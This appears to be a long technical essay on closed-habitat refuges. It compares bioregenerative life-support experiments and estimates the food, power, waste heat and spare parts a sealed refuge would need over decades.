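The 370-day Lunar Palace 365 experiment remains the benchmark. *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics* (2025) contrasts it with NASA's programme, which the agency phased out and has no current plans to revive. Some newer work draws further results from the experiment, including *Temporal dynamics of human gut microbiota* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which studies the crew's gut microbes.

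| Habitat | Crew | Longest run | Crop area per person | Food grown inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bios-3, Russia | 2 or 3 | 6 months | 32 m² (last run) | 48–93%, accounts differ |
| CEEF, Japan | 2, plus 2 goats | 4 weeks | 75 m² | 90% |
| Shenzhen, China | 4 | 180 days | 65 m² | 55% |
| Lunar Palace 365, China | 4 | 370 days | 30 m² | 73% |

The figures for Bios-3 vary partly because they come from different experiments, but the highest, 93 percent, is hard to believe. Gitelson and Lisovsky give it alongside a harvest of 681 grams of edible dry matter a day. That is less than NASA's allowance of about 800 grams for one person, and Bios-3 never housed just one person for an entire run. The 93 percent may refer only to the plant-based part of the diet.

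Japan's Closed Ecology Experiment Facilities (CEEF) grew the largest share of its food, but never for longer than four weeks. Tako, Masuda and colleagues report in *Major achievements of material circulation* that two people and two goats lived on 23 crops, which staff had started growing 20 weeks before anyone moved in. Staff also took some of the harvest outside for threshing and hulling. According to *Estimation of Flows of Carbon and Oxygen in the CEEF System* (2005), the plan had been to work up to a four-month closure by 2009.

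CEEF's weak point was burning its waste. The equipment had problems on 11 of the 28 days of the last run, and the staff processed some of the waste with outside air. Even when the equipment worked, it leaked about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, as much as one person exhales, which the staff replaced from an outside supply. *Development of Nitrogen Recycling Strategies for Bioregenerative Life Support Systems in Space* reports that the facility also recovered no nitrogen from the waste it burned.

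The Shenzhen test is weaker evidence than its length suggests. *Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation*, a medical study of the crew, reports that the operators ventilated the cabins when oxygen fell below 19 percent or carbon dioxide below 500 parts per million, so fresh air could correct an imbalance that would have grown in a refuge. The crew also ate less over time. Their intake fell from about 2,600 kilocalories a day in the first month to 2,000 in the fifth, and fat fell from 35 to 14 percent of their diet, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*.

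The International Space Station uses machines instead of crops to recycle water, and they have recovered 98 percent of the crew's water, NASA's goal for long missions away from Earth. The last gain came from drying the salty brine left over from distilling urine. *Brine Processor Assembly 2023-24* explains that the brine sits in a bladder whose membrane lets water vapour into the cabin air, where other machines collect it. The crew has to replace the bladders, so the recycling still uses up supplies.

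The station recovers much less of its oxygen, because its treatment of exhaled carbon dioxide needs more hydrogen than it has:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

Electrolysis produces two molecules of hydrogen for each molecule of oxygen, so making two molecules of oxygen leaves enough hydrogen to treat one molecule of carbon dioxide. That reaction produces methane and enough water to make one new molecule of oxygen, so even a perfect loop returns only half the oxygen that people breathe. The station makes the rest by splitting more water. A refuge could recover more by breaking down the methane to reuse its hydrogen, or by using plants to turn carbon dioxide into oxygen, as Lunar Palace 1 did.

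### Why 98.2 percent flatters the system

Fu and colleagues report that Lunar Palace 365 recycled 98.2 percent of the "materials crucial for human survival". This percentage is measured by mass, and water makes up even more of the total than it does in NASA's figures. Each day, each crew member used 18.6 kilograms of water, roughly 0.8 kilograms of oxygen and half a kilogram of dry food. A habitat that recycled all its water and oxygen but grew no food would recycle about 97 percent of the total, compared with 88 percent using NASA's figures.

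Suppose the crew had started with six months' supply of everything. By the formula T / (1 − C), a closure of 98.2 percent would make it last 28 years. But the farm grew only 73 percent of the food, so the food would have run out after 22 months.

Earlier experiments show the same effect. Bios-3's predecessor, Bios-1, was about 20 percent closed in 1965, when a tank of algae renewed one person's air. In 1968 the team raised this to between 80 and 85 percent by recycling water. Ivanova, Derendiayeva and colleagues at a Moscow institute increased the share of food that their system produced from 9 to 26 percent, and its closure rose from 90 to 92 percent (*Higher Plants in a Biological Life Support System for Man*, 1996).

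The closure figure also depends on how much people wash. At 20 kilograms of throughput per person per day, the 1.8 percent that Lunar Palace 365 did not recycle comes to 0.36 kilograms. If the crew had lived on NASA's 4.8 kilograms a day, with no washing water, the same loss would have meant 92.5 percent closure. If the team had also counted the 181 litres per person that passed through the plants each day, closure would have been 99.8 percent. Neither change would have affected how much the crew depended on supplies, so kilograms lost per person per day is a better measure for comparing habitats.

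A loss of 0.36 kilograms a day sounds small, but for 100 people over a century it adds up:

0.36 kg × 100 people × 36,525 days ≈ 1,300 tonnes

This is only a rough estimate of what such a refuge would need. Based on the crew's calorie intake, the missing dry food was about 0.13 kilograms per person per day, or about 470 tonnes over the century. The remainder presumably includes the water in imported food and other supplies. The estimate leaves out replacements for worn-out equipment and leaked air.

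Apart from what leaked out, the 1,300 tonnes would pile up as residue, ash, brine and dried faeces. A refuge with enough energy and a small chemical plant could in principle turn this waste back into carbon dioxide, water and fertiliser. A refuge without them would need a steady supply from outside and somewhere to put the waste. On Earth or Mars it might dig for some of what it lacked, but in orbit it would have to bring in everything.

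Growing the last part of the diet also takes a lot of space. Salisbury and colleagues estimate that raising closure from 95 to 99 percent would increase the farm from 30 to 56 square metres per person, mainly because animals turn so little of their feed into meat. People in a refuge could manage with a smaller farm by giving up meat, which the Krasnoyarsk team hardly considered, since "Siberians must have their meat!" At Lunar Palace 365's yields, replacing all the outside food with crops would take about 44 more square metres for the four people, an increase of just over a third. People living on crops alone would still need a source of vitamin B12, which plants do not provide.

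### Nutrients that run out and metals that build up

People and plants also need small amounts of elements such as iodine, zinc and iron, which are easier to store than to recycle. An adult needs about 150 micrograms of iodine a day, so 100 people would use little more than half a kilogram in a century. The danger is that planners might forget one of these elements, or that a slow loss might go unnoticed for years, until people or crops fall ill.

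Plants need large amounts of nitrogen, potassium, phosphorus and a few other elements, and stored supplies are a poor way to meet that need over the long term. At Bios-3's rate of 350 grams of plant chemicals per person per day, 100 people would use nearly 1,300 tonnes in a century. A refuge meant to last for generations would have to return its ash and sewage to its fields.

The more thoroughly a sealed habitat recycles its waste, the more unwanted substances accumulate. Urine contains sodium from table salt, which most crops barely use, and the sodium built up in Bios-3's nutrient solution and plants. The buildup did no harm in five months, but over several decades it would probably ruin the solution unless someone removed the salt.

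By the end of the second Bios-3 run, nickel, aluminium, chromium and lead levels in the plants and nutrient solution were 10 to 20 times higher than at the start. The team traced the metals to solder, new steel, a water filter and the catalyst in an air purifier. None reached harmful levels, and using different materials in the third run stopped the buildup in the plants. Gitelson and Lisovsky still consider trace elements hard to control, because microbes actively release them from construction materials and different organisms concentrate them in different ways. A habitat that people constantly repair with whatever metal they have would keep facing this problem.

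### When a harvest fails

Gitelson and Lisovsky say that machines, not biology, caused every system failure in their many years of experiments. They argue that populations of organisms, unlike pumps, can repair themselves, because a single surviving cell can regrow a whole tank of algae. Results from Lunar Palace 1 are also somewhat reassuring about mould. In *Surface fungal diversity and several mycotoxin-related genes' expression profiles*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2022) found that most of the fungi on its surfaces came from the plants, but that genes for making several fungal poisons were no more common in one place or with one crew than another.

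This record is less reassuring for food than for air. Algae can regrow from one cell, but people cannot live on algae, which contain almost no carbohydrate. In a 1997 article, Gitelson, Lisovsky and Salisbury describe microbes multiplying more than a thousandfold on ailing plants in the first Bios-3 run, which could have stopped the system. Afterwards the crew wore masks around the crops and used clean linen from storage instead of washing it, which works for only a few months.

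The clearest case of crop failure comes from Ivanova and colleagues. They sowed wheat in batches so that some would ripen about once a week. The ears were almost empty on days 55, 62 and 69. Four good harvests followed, and then the yield collapsed again. The plants grew vigorously and made plenty of oxygen throughout, so instruments that monitored only the air would have given no warning. The wheat had also failed when nobody was living in the system, which rules out the crew and their waste as the cause.

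The researchers never found the reason. One possible cause is ethylene, a gas that plants give off and that can build up in sealed air. Wheat on the Russian space station Mir grew well in 1996 but produced only sterile heads. Salisbury and colleagues attributed this to ethylene, but nobody has shown that it caused the problem in Moscow. Sterile wheat would leave a refuge's occupants without grain for bread or seed for the next sowing, so they would need to keep seed from several good years.

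The food reserve needed to cover such a failure depends on how long new crops take to ripen. The Moscow wheat took 65 days from sowing to harvest. At CEEF, rice took 119 days including its time as seedlings, and peanuts took 140. The staff also needed 140 days to bring the whole farm into steady production. If a refuge lost every crop at once, 100 people would need about 11 tonnes of dry food to last 140 days. In practice they would need more, because they would have to find the cause and clean the growing rooms before replanting, and the new crop might fail too. A full year's reserve would be 29 tonnes, which is small compared with the century's losses.

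Food alone would not keep them alive, because the farm also renews the air. Over the same 140 days, 100 people would consume 11.5 tonnes of oxygen and exhale 14.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The refuge would need stored oxygen or machines to make it, and some way to hold the carbon dioxide until the new plants could use it. The crew would also have to keep the dead crops dry, or microbes would rot them and use up more oxygen.

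Dividing the farm makes a total loss less likely. In Bios-3, each compartment could run separately. If a farm had ten such rooms, losing one for 140 days would reduce the harvest by only 14 days' worth of food. The protection depends on how separate the rooms are, since a shared water supply can spread disease to all of them and shared air can spread ethylene. After a total loss, the occupants would be vulnerable for a long time, because a farm that grows 10 percent more than people eat would take nearly four years to replace 140 days of stores.

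## Power and waste heat

An adult's body gives off between 100 and 140 watts of heat. A sealed refuge needs many times that much power for each person, mainly because growing food under lamps wastes nearly all the electricity it uses.

Suppose each person depends on 30 square metres of crops, as in Lunar Palace 365, and the lamps shine day and night. Growers measure light by counting photons in micromoles, each about 600 million billion photons. A reasonable supply is 500 micromoles per square metre per second, roughly a quarter of full midday sun. Good LED lamps produce about 3 micromoles per joule of electricity, so each person's lamps draw

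30 m² × 500 µmol/m²/s ÷ 3 µmol/J = 5,000 watts

The lamps for eight billion people would take 40 terawatts. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of energy from all sources, and about 3.5 terawatts of electricity. Those people's bodies run on 800 gigawatts, a fiftieth of what the lamps would take.

Real indoor farms do no better than this example. *Vertical farming limitations and potential demonstrated by back-of-the-envelope calculations* (Lovat, Noor and Milo, 2025) compared 19 studies and found that between 0.4 and 1.9 percent of the electricity ended up as energy in food. One commercial farm used 10 kilowatt-hours to grow a kilogram of lettuce, which contains 0.1 kilowatt-hours of energy. The paper takes 1 to 2 percent as the best current practice. At that efficiency, NASA's 82-kilogram crew member would need 7 to 14 kilowatts. The example's power figure is lower because it leaves out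 pumps and air conditioning, and because 30 square metres grew only 73 percent of the diet in Lunar Palace 365.

Even 2 percent is probably optimistic for a refuge, because people cannot live on lettuce and would need a staple such as wheat. People eat almost all of a lettuce but only about half of a wheat plant, so wheat should be about half as efficient.

Better lamps would help only a little. According to *Food for thought*, a review of vertical farming, red LEDs already turn 81 percent of their electricity into light and blue ones 93 percent. A farm lit entirely by such red LEDs would need 3.4 kilowatts in the example, and one with perfect red LEDs would still need 2.7. Most of the remaining loss is in the plants, which store at most about a tenth of the light's energy. Lovat and colleagues think indoor farms might eventually reach an overall efficiency of 10 percent, but only with better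 plants as well as better lamps.

Using sunlight instead of lamps saves electricity but also brings in heat. The light in the example carries about 3.3 kilowatts, and roughly as much again would arrive as infrared, which plants cannot use. Unless the glass filtered out the infrared, a greenhouse would take in more heat than the lamps would have produced. Biosphere 2 grew its crops in sunlight and still drew 100 kilowatts of electricity per crew member, partly for cooling. Glass also breaks easily, and after a catastrophe on Earth, smoke or dust might block the sunlight the crops needed.

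### Food without plants

Baum and colleagues consider several ways to feed people in a refuge cut off from the Earth's surface. Stored food takes up much of the space. Photosynthesis helps keep the air fresh but could make the refuge depend on the surface again, for instance if the light has to come from there. They favour chemical synthesis because it uses less energy.

Bacteria that live on hydrogen could also feed a habitat, and companies already produce them. Electrolysis splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. In a tank of warm water, the bacteria combine the hydrogen with some of the oxygen and use the energy to grow from carbon dioxide and ammonia. Machines then spin the cells out of the water and dry them into a powder that looks like flour. The leftover oxygen is about as much as a person needs to metabolize the food, so the process renews the air much as a farm does.

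Alvarado, García Martínez and colleagues calculated in *Food in space from hydrogen oxidizing bacteria* (2020) that feeding five astronauts on these bacteria would take 3.8 kilowatts, or about 0.8 kilowatts each, compared with 17.1 kilowatts for algae grown under lamps. The bacteria would need a 62-litre tank and the algae 1,780 litres. The researchers got these results by adding up the energy each step should need and assuming an overall efficiency of 18 percent.

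That now looks a little generous. In *Global potential of sustainable single-cell protein based on variable renewable electricity*, Fasihi, Jouzi and colleagues (2025) used design data from Solar Foods, a Finnish company with a working demonstration plant, whose chief executive is a co-author. They expect a full-scale plant in 2030 to use 45.5 to 47.5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of dry cells, over half of it for splitting water. Earlier studies put the total at 37.8 kilowatt-hours or less. The newer estimate works out at about 12 percent efficiency, or 1.2 kilowatts per person. Eight billion people would need 9 terawatts, less than half of present energy use but more than twice the world's electricity.

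The technology exists at the scale of a refuge. According to CleanTechnica's *Green Hydrogen Goes To Bat For Sustainable Food Systems* (2024), Solar Foods designed its first factory to make up to 160 tonnes a year. That would cover the calories of about 700 people. VegOut's *Solar Foods just landed €77.8M from Business Finland for a factory* (2026) reports plans for a 12,800-tonne factory to open in 2028.

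But nobody could live on the powder alone. It is 50 to 65 percent protein, so a person who got all their calories from it would eat at least 300 grams of protein a day, about three times what astronauts eat and more than the liver can process for long. The rest of the diet would have to supply fat and carbohydrate. *Power-to-food* (García Martínez, Lazouski and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of making food from carbon dioxide and found that synthetic fats, like the bacteria, exceed 10 percent efficiency. Synthetic carbohydrates did badly, at least on cost. Hann, Overa and colleagues grew yeast, mushroom-producing fungi and algae in the dark on acetate, a simple compound that electricity can make from carbon dioxide, and these could add some variety.

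Ordinary crops would use most of the power even if they supplied only a small share of the calories. If bacteria and synthetic fat supplied four-fifths of the calories at 12 percent efficiency, and crops supplied the rest at 2 percent, each person would need 2.3 kilowatts, 1.4 of them for the crops. People could still accept that power use to have bread and vegetables.

Machines that renew air and water add to the total. Alvarado and colleagues give 5.1 kilowatts for those on the International Space Station, which can support nine people.

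| Use | Continuous power per person |
|---|---|
| The body's own heat | 0.1–0.14 kW |
| Machines for air and water, as on the space station | 0.6 kW |
| Food from bacteria | 0.8–1.2 kW |
| Algae under lamps | 3.4 kW |
| Crops under lamps | 5–14 kW |

Cooking, workshops and factories for spare parts would need additional power. A refuge that relied on crops grown under lamps would therefore need about 10 kilowatts per person, or a megawatt for a hundred people.

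### Fuel and parts for fifty years

A nuclear reactor could supply that megawatt from very little fuel. At a typical efficiency of one-third, it would produce 3 megawatts of heat. Large power stations get about 50 megawatt-days of heat from each kilogram of uranium fuel, so fifty years would take

3 MW × 18,260 days ÷ 50 MW-days/kg ≈ 1,100 kg

Small reactors usually get less energy from each kilogram of uranium, but even five times as much fuel would fit in a small room. Some submarine reactors run for over thirty years on one load of fuel. The parts are a bigger problem than the uranium, because pumps, valves, turbines and instruments wear out, and neutrons gradually make the steel around the core brittle. A refuge could store spare pumps, but it would have trouble replacing a reactor vessel.

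Geothermal power uses no fuel, but it gradually cools the rock that supplies its heat. Heat flows out of the Earth at less than a tenth of a watt per square metre, so a plant that converted 10% of that heat into electricity would need the flow from more than 100 square kilometres to produce a megawatt. In practice, wells draw on heat stored in the rock. Over fifty years, a one-megawatt plant would cool a block about 500 metres on each side by 50 °C. Its operators would have to drill new wells as the old ones cooled, and hot, salty water would corrode and clog the pipes.

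Such a plant also needs somewhere cold to send its waste heat. Derctuo's *Fossil geothermal*, a personal technical note, points out that a larger volume of shallower rock could serve instead of the surface. If that rock were hot too, the plant would produce less power. With a source at 200 °C, any engine can turn at most 38 percent of the heat into work when the cold side is at 20 °C, and at most 21 percent when it is at 100 °C.

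In space near Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. Panels that convert 30 percent of it would need 12 square metres to run one person's 5 kilowatts of lamps. On Earth's surface, where night, weather and the air reduce the average to about 200 watts per square metre, ordinary panels would need about ten times that area.

Solar panels need no fuel, but radiation damages them. A panel that loses 1 percent of its output each year has 61 percent left after fifty years, and at 2 percent a year it has 36 percent. Habitats that pass through shadow also need batteries, which wear out sooner than the panels. Alvarado and colleagues chose a reactor over panels because the station, the Moon and Mars are in darkness about half the time and Martian dust storms can last for weeks. A habitat in its own orbit around the Sun would avoid the darkness. For a refuge on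 or under a ruined Earth, a reactor looks like the best choice, provided its builders stocked it while the surrounding economy could still supply it.

### Why the heat has to leave

Nearly all this power ends up as heat inside the refuge. Leaves absorb the lamplight and use most of its energy to evaporate water, and the vapour releases that energy as heat when it condenses. The 1 or 2 percent stored in food turns into heat when people eat it, and the energy in the straw turns into heat when microbes break it down.

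Body heat alone can overheat a small sealed room. *Estimation of Metabolic Heat Input for Refuge Alternative Thermal Testing and Simulation*, a US government study of emergency chambers in coal mines, puts the highest likely output at 113 to 134 watts per miner. According to *Analysis of Heat Loss Mechanisms for Mobile Tent-Type Refuge Alternatives* (2016), such chambers must keep the apparent temperature, which takes humidity into account, below 35 °C for 96 hours. A refuge with lamp-lit crops would produce about 5 kilowatts of heat per person, roughly forty times as much as a miner's body, and would have to shed it for decades. Without cooling, that heat would warm 2,000 cubic metres of air per person by one degree every eight minutes, though walls, soil and water would absorb some of it.

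In a vacuum, the only way to get rid of heat without throwing away material is to radiate it. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a surface of area A at absolute temperature T radiates

P = εσAT⁴

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power and ε, the emissivity, is about 0.9 for a good radiator coating. At 22 °C, or 295 kelvin, each square metre radiates 387 watts. One person's 5 kilowatts would need 13 square metres facing empty space, and a hundred people would need 1,300. A flat panel that radiates from both sides could be half that size. A real radiator would need to be somewhat larger, because it has to be cooler than the room for heat to flow into it, and because it absorbs heat from the Sun or a nearby planet.

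A radiator's heat output rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so hotter radiators can be much smaller. At 100 °C, shedding the same 5 kilowatts would take only 5 square metres of radiator, but a heat pump would first have to raise the heat to that temperature. A reactor's waste heat is already at a high temperature, so it is easier to shed than the warmth of a greenhouse.

Radiators are heavy as well as large. The space station's weigh 6,736 kilograms and can reject 70 kilowatts of heat, according to Alvarado and colleagues. Using less power to produce food leaves less heat to reject, so it also reduces the radiator mass needed. At the station's ratio, rejecting 5 kilowatts per person would take about 480 kilograms of radiator, while the 1.2 kilowatts for food from bacteria would take about 115.

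### Rock, groundwater and ice

A refuge on Earth can release heat into its surroundings, but this becomes harder the deeper it is. Baum and colleagues treat waste heat as one of the main obstacles to surface-independence, their standard of complete isolation from the Earth's surface, which is meant to protect people from both the catastrophe and dangerous survivors. A bunker that meets this standard may be unable to release its heat into the open air, the easiest place to put it. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving*, find that islands meet the standard only in part, since ships and aircraft can reach them.

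Baum and colleagues suggest sending the heat into rock or groundwater, or building the refuge in a glacier. Rock is always available but conducts heat poorly. For a spherical cavern of radius a, in rock of thermal conductivity k that is cooler than the cavern by ΔT, the heat flow after a time t is

Q = 4πkaΔT × (1 + a/√(παt))

where α, the thermal diffusivity, measures how fast warmth spreads through the rock. Take a cavern 20 metres in radius, big enough for about 17 people at 2,000 cubic metres each, in granite that starts at 12 °C. The granite would absorb 21 kilowatts after a year but only 10 after thirty years, because the rock nearest the cavern warms up. With lamp-lit crops, the 17 people would produce 85 kilowatts. Even with food from bacteria and machines for air and water, they would produce about 30.

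Pipes can spread the heat through much more rock, as Baum and colleagues propose. To absorb 85 kilowatts for thirty years while warming by 10 °C, a block of granite would have to be about 150 metres on each side, roughly a hundred times the volume of the cavern. Drilling for that many pipes would be tedious but routine. The refuge could also run the pipes hotter, at 60 °C. The same rock would then absorb heat almost five times as fast, but the system would take about a quarter more power. Hot rock can also crack. In one US experiment on rock as a heat sink, thermal stress and moisture caused severe structural failures.

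Flowing groundwater is far better because it carries the heat away. If the water warms by 10 °C, only 0.12 litres a second will remove one person's 5 kilowatts of heat, and about 1,000 cubic metres a day will do so for a hundred people. The water must keep flowing, so a refuge beside still groundwater would gain much less.

Ice absorbs a great deal of heat as it melts. Five kilowatts of lamp heat per person would melt 1.3 tonnes of ice a day for each person, or about 47,000 tonnes a year for a hundred people. The US Army used ice as a heat sink at Camp Century, a base it dug into the Greenland ice sheet, where a water well melted into the ice absorbed heat from the coolant of the camp's nuclear reactor. *Development of Glacier Subsurface Water Supply and Sewage Systems* (Rodriguez, 1963) describes how engineers melted a shaft with steam until they reached ice dense enough to hold water, then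 melted out a pool and pumped water from it. The camp used about 38 cubic metres of water a day. Melting enough ice to supply that takes about 150 kilowatts, equal to the lamp heat for 30 people.

Rodriguez concluded that such wells work as heat sinks for reactors, but the pump motors burned out several times, and to replace them the crew had to pull long strings of pipe out of the well. While they worked, no steam could go down and the pool began to refreeze. At Camp Century this meant less water to pump, but in a refuge that relied on the well for cooling, heat would build up indoors until the repair was finished. Rodriguez's remedy was to hang a separate pipe for each job, so that one could fail without stopping the others.

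### Cooling a refuge on a hotter planet

Heat flows out by itself only while the surroundings are cooler than the room. If they are hotter, a heat pump must push it out, as a refrigerator does. The least power W that can move heat Q from a room at 22 °C to surroundings at 100 °C is

W = Q × (T_out − T_in) / T_in = Q × 78/295 ≈ 0.26 Q

with both temperatures in kelvin. For 5 kilowatts of heat this is 1.3 kilowatts. Real heat pumps need about twice the minimum, or 2.6 kilowatts. They would also have to remove heat that leaks in through the walls. With 100 square metres of wall per person and 30 centimetres of good foam insulation, the leak would be about 0.8 kilowatts, which brings the pump's share to about 3 kilowatts. A person who needed 5 kilowatts on a cool planet would need 8 on this one.

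A refuge with a reactor could supply that much power, but the cooling could never safely stop. If the pump broke, even with the lamps off, body heat and heat leaking in from outside would warm the air to 35 °C in about nine and a half hours, assuming only the air absorbed the heat. Tanks of cold water or ice would slow the warming. The power plant would also be less efficient, because it would have to release its waste heat into surroundings at 100 °C. For steam at 300 °C, the theoretical limit on efficiency falls from 49 to 35 percent.

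How soon a refuge would face such conditions depends on where it releases its waste heat. Outdoor air would warm first. Shallow groundwater would warm next, because rain and rivers refill it, and it might run out if factories pumped it.

Rock would stay cool for much longer. If the surface suddenly became 80 °C hotter and stayed that way, granite 100 metres down would warm by only 3 or 4 °C in thirty years, but by about 22 °C in a century. Rock that started at 12 °C would reach room temperature after about fifty years, even without any heat from the refuge. Digging deeper delays this warming, but rock starts out about 25 °C hotter for every kilometre of depth.

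Thick ice could also outlast several decades of extreme heating. An extra 100 watts per square metre over the whole planet would be about 2,500 times the power people now use. It would melt about 10 metres of an ice sheet a year, so ice 3 kilometres thick would last three centuries. A refuge 100 metres down would lose its roof in ten years, however, and its occupants would have to move deeper or build elsewhere.

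The deep ocean is probably the best heat sink on Earth. Most of it is below 4 °C, and heating at the same 100 watts per square metre would take about a century to warm all of it by 20 °C. The bottom would probably warm more slowly than the average, since warm water rises. An underwater refuge could shed its heat through its hull and a few pipes for as long as the water stayed cool, though the warm plume might reveal its location. Radiators in space would keep working however hot the Earth became, if they had a clear view of empty sky.

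## Spare parts, repairs and the number of people needed

A refuge's air, food, power and cooling all depend on machines that wear out. People can reuse carbon and water, but someone has to make a new bearing when the old one wears out. On Earth, the owner of a broken pump orders another from a factory, which buys its steel, seals and chips from other factories. Without such suppliers, a refuge could fail within a few years because it couldn't replace a single part, even if it recycled its air and food perfectly.

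The longest record comes from the International Space Station, where people have lived continuously since November 2000. This record doesn't show that life support can run for decades unaided because, as Owens and de Weck point out in *Limitations of Reliability for Long-Endurance Human Spaceflight*, the station has never had to operate for long without resupply. Cargo arrives about every three months, whereas a trip to Mars and back would take about 1,100 days. Even with these deliveries, the station is wearing out. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) warns that running it past 2030 would take significant funding and mean accepting more risk.

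### What breaks on the space station

On the International Space Station, a small pump feeds the urine recycler's distiller. By February 2018 the pump had failed nine times, though engineers had expected about one failure in that much operating time. It was the worst of 50 replaceable life-support units that Owens and de Weck (2018) examined in *International Space Station Operational Experience and its Impacts on Future Mission Supportability*. Half the units had proved more reliable than predicted and 18 percent less reliable. For the rest, nobody had yet revised the original estimate, mostly because the units had not failed but had run too briefly to justify a revision.

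The parts that did better than estimated do little to make up for those that did worse, because one missing part can stop a whole system. If planners had used the original estimates to pack spares for a 1,200-day mission, aiming for a 99 percent chance of having enough, their real chance would have been 89 percent. With the corrected failure rates, 1.4 tonnes of equipment needs 9.7 tonnes of spares for a 99.5 percent chance of lasting 1,200 days.

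The spares weigh seven times as much as the equipment because nobody knows which parts will fail. Cirillo, Goodliff and colleagues report in *Supportability for Beyond Low Earth Orbit Missions* that over 95 percent of the station's spares will probably never be used. A mission without deliveries still has to carry such spares.

Mars One, a private venture, planned to send four people to Mars every 26 months with no return flights. *An Independent Assessment of the Technical Feasibility of the Mars One Mission* (Do, Ho and colleagues, 2014), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated that the first four settlers would need about 13.5 tonnes of spares for two years if they grew their own food, and 10.4 tonnes if they ate stored food. By NASA's figure of 4.8 kilograms per person per day, four people with no recycling would use 14 tonnes of food, oxygen and drinking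 water in that time, so the spares for the recycling machines would weigh almost as much as the supplies the machines were meant to save.

Each new crew would bring more machines to maintain, and after 130 months spares would make up 62 percent of the mass arriving from Earth. In an updated analysis with the same title, Do, Owens and colleagues (2015) estimate that by the fifth crew, launching only part of the equipment and spares would cost about half of NASA's annual budget. Mars One's plan was unusually weak, but any settlement that grows faster than its ability to make parts would also need more and more spares from Earth.

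Identical spares don't help when a part fails because of its design. Jones (2016), of NASA's Ames Research Center, argues from the station's history that some life-support failures will recur until engineers change the design. Engineers on the ground redesign parts for the station and send up new versions, but in a refuge the occupants or their AIs would have to find the fault, design a replacement and build it.

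The station's crew can also leave much of the diagnosis to others. Spaceflight101's *Maintenance Work on Tap for Space Station Crew* describes a week of faults that left the station briefly unable to remove carbon dioxide from its air. Recovery took the six crew members over 15 hours, with Mission Control directing the work. Stromgren, Escobar and colleagues write in *Predicting Crew Time Allocations for Lunar Orbital Missions* that maintenance is one of the main things that keep astronauts from doing research. This is the case even though astronauts neither make their own spares nor train their replacements.

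### How many spares are enough

Suppose a part fails at random at an average rate of λ times a year, and a refuge starts with one installed and n spares. The chance that they last t years is

P = e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)ⁿ/n!]

The terms in brackets cover no failures, one failure and so on up to n. If the part fails once a year on average, a refuge should expect 10 failures in ten years, but it needs 18 spares for a 99 percent chance of having enough. Over a hundred years, it should expect 100 failures and needs 124 spares for the same chance. The margin above expected failures falls from 80 percent to 24 percent because years with many failures and years with few tend to balance out over a longer period.

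Most parts in a life-support system fail far less often. If the refuge depends on 1,000 different parts, each of which fails once in 1,000 years on average, it should again expect 10 failures in ten years. Those failures could be in any of the parts, so the refuge would need about 1,800 spares to have a 99 percent chance of covering them all.

| What the refuge must cover, with 99% confidence | Spares for 10 years | Spares for 100 years |
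|---|---|---|
| One part that fails yearly | 18 | 124 |
| 1,000 different parts that each fail once in 1,000 years | about 1,800 | about 2,960 |
| The same 1,000 parts, each made when it fails | material for 18 | material for 124 |

For rare failures, a stock of spares that covers the first ten years needs to be only about 60 percent larger to cover a century, because nearly all of it is still unused after ten years. Multiplying the station's 9.7 tonnes by thirty gives about 300 tonnes for a century. That is probably far too high, but even 300 tonnes would fit in a modest warehouse. That mass would be a serious burden for a refuge on Mars but not for a bunker.

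The calculation assumes that planners know the failure rates. If the part expected to fail once a year fails twice a year, 18 spares have only a 38 percent chance of lasting ten years. If it fails 7.8 times as often as predicted, as the urine pump did, the spares will run out in about two and a half years. Stromgren, Goodliff and colleagues found in *The Threat of Uncertainty* that a Mars ship would need 6 tonnes of spares if failure rates were known perfectly, but 12 to 17 tonnes, or slightly more, to allow for the uncertainty.

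Making parts more reliable is a poor substitute for spares. Owens and de Weck calculate that a machine with no spare would need to average 3,000 years between failures to have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a 1,100-day mission. With one spare, 66 years would be enough, and with four spares, just over four years.

The formula also assumes that parts do not deteriorate in storage, but many do. Batteries lose capacity, lubricants separate and some rubbers harden. On Earth, where weight hardly matters, this deterioration and unforeseen failures are more likely to end a refuge than a lack of storage space.

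### What a small workshop cannot make

The last row of the table shows why engineers want to make parts on demand. A workshop that could produce any of the 1,000 parts would need only enough material for 18 parts to cover ten years, and it would not matter much if planners had misjudged which parts would fail. However, some parts can only be made with the support of a wider industry.

| Goods | Why they are hard to make | What would help |
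|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Factories cost billions of dollars and need extremely pure chemicals | A large stock, plus crude chips for simple controls |
| Rubber seals | Synthetic rubber needs a chemical plant, and common nitrile seals keep for about 15 years | Longer-lasting rubbers, or metal seals |
| Medicines | There are hundreds, each with its own process, and insulin spoils within a few years | Microbes that make antibiotics and insulin |
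| Catalysts and membranes | They use rare metals and special plastics | Recovering the metals from used ones |
| Lamps | LEDs are crystals grown from pure gases in special reactors | A large stock, or food that needs no light |

Many of these goods are light, so a refuge could start with enough for generations. A good LED dims noticeably after about 50,000 hours, or about six years of constant use, so a century of lighting would take 17 or 18 sets. If each LED handled one watt and weighed 20 milligrams, a hundred people's lamps would use up about 9 million of them in that time, weighing less than 200 kilograms in total. The circuit boards and power supplies would weigh much more, but they are easier to make or repair.

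No small community could make a modern processor, but a pump controller can use a much simpler chip. In 2021 a student in New Jersey made chips in his parents' garage with about 1,200 transistors each, roughly what industry could do in the early 1970s. But he bought his silicon, chemicals and second-hand equipment from an existing industry, which a refuge would not have. A refuge could store modern chips for its computers and learn to make simple ones before the stock ran out.

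A sensible plan would therefore be to make heavy, simple parts such as pipes, tanks and pump housings inside the habitat, and to store light, complicated ones. Engineers who design self-copying factories call the stored parts "vitamins". This could work for a long time, but the stock would eventually run out unless the people inside gradually learned to make the vitamins too.

3D printing has made some progress with simple parts. The space station has had a plastic printer since 2014 and a metal one since 2024, though the metal printer makes only pieces small enough to hold in one hand. Cirillo and colleagues, writing before either arrived, thought printing would probably not help with the most likely failures, which are in electronic cards, motors, switches and seals. That is still a fair objection to a printer alone, because even if it makes a motor's casing, somebody has to wind the coils,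 fit the bearings and test the result.

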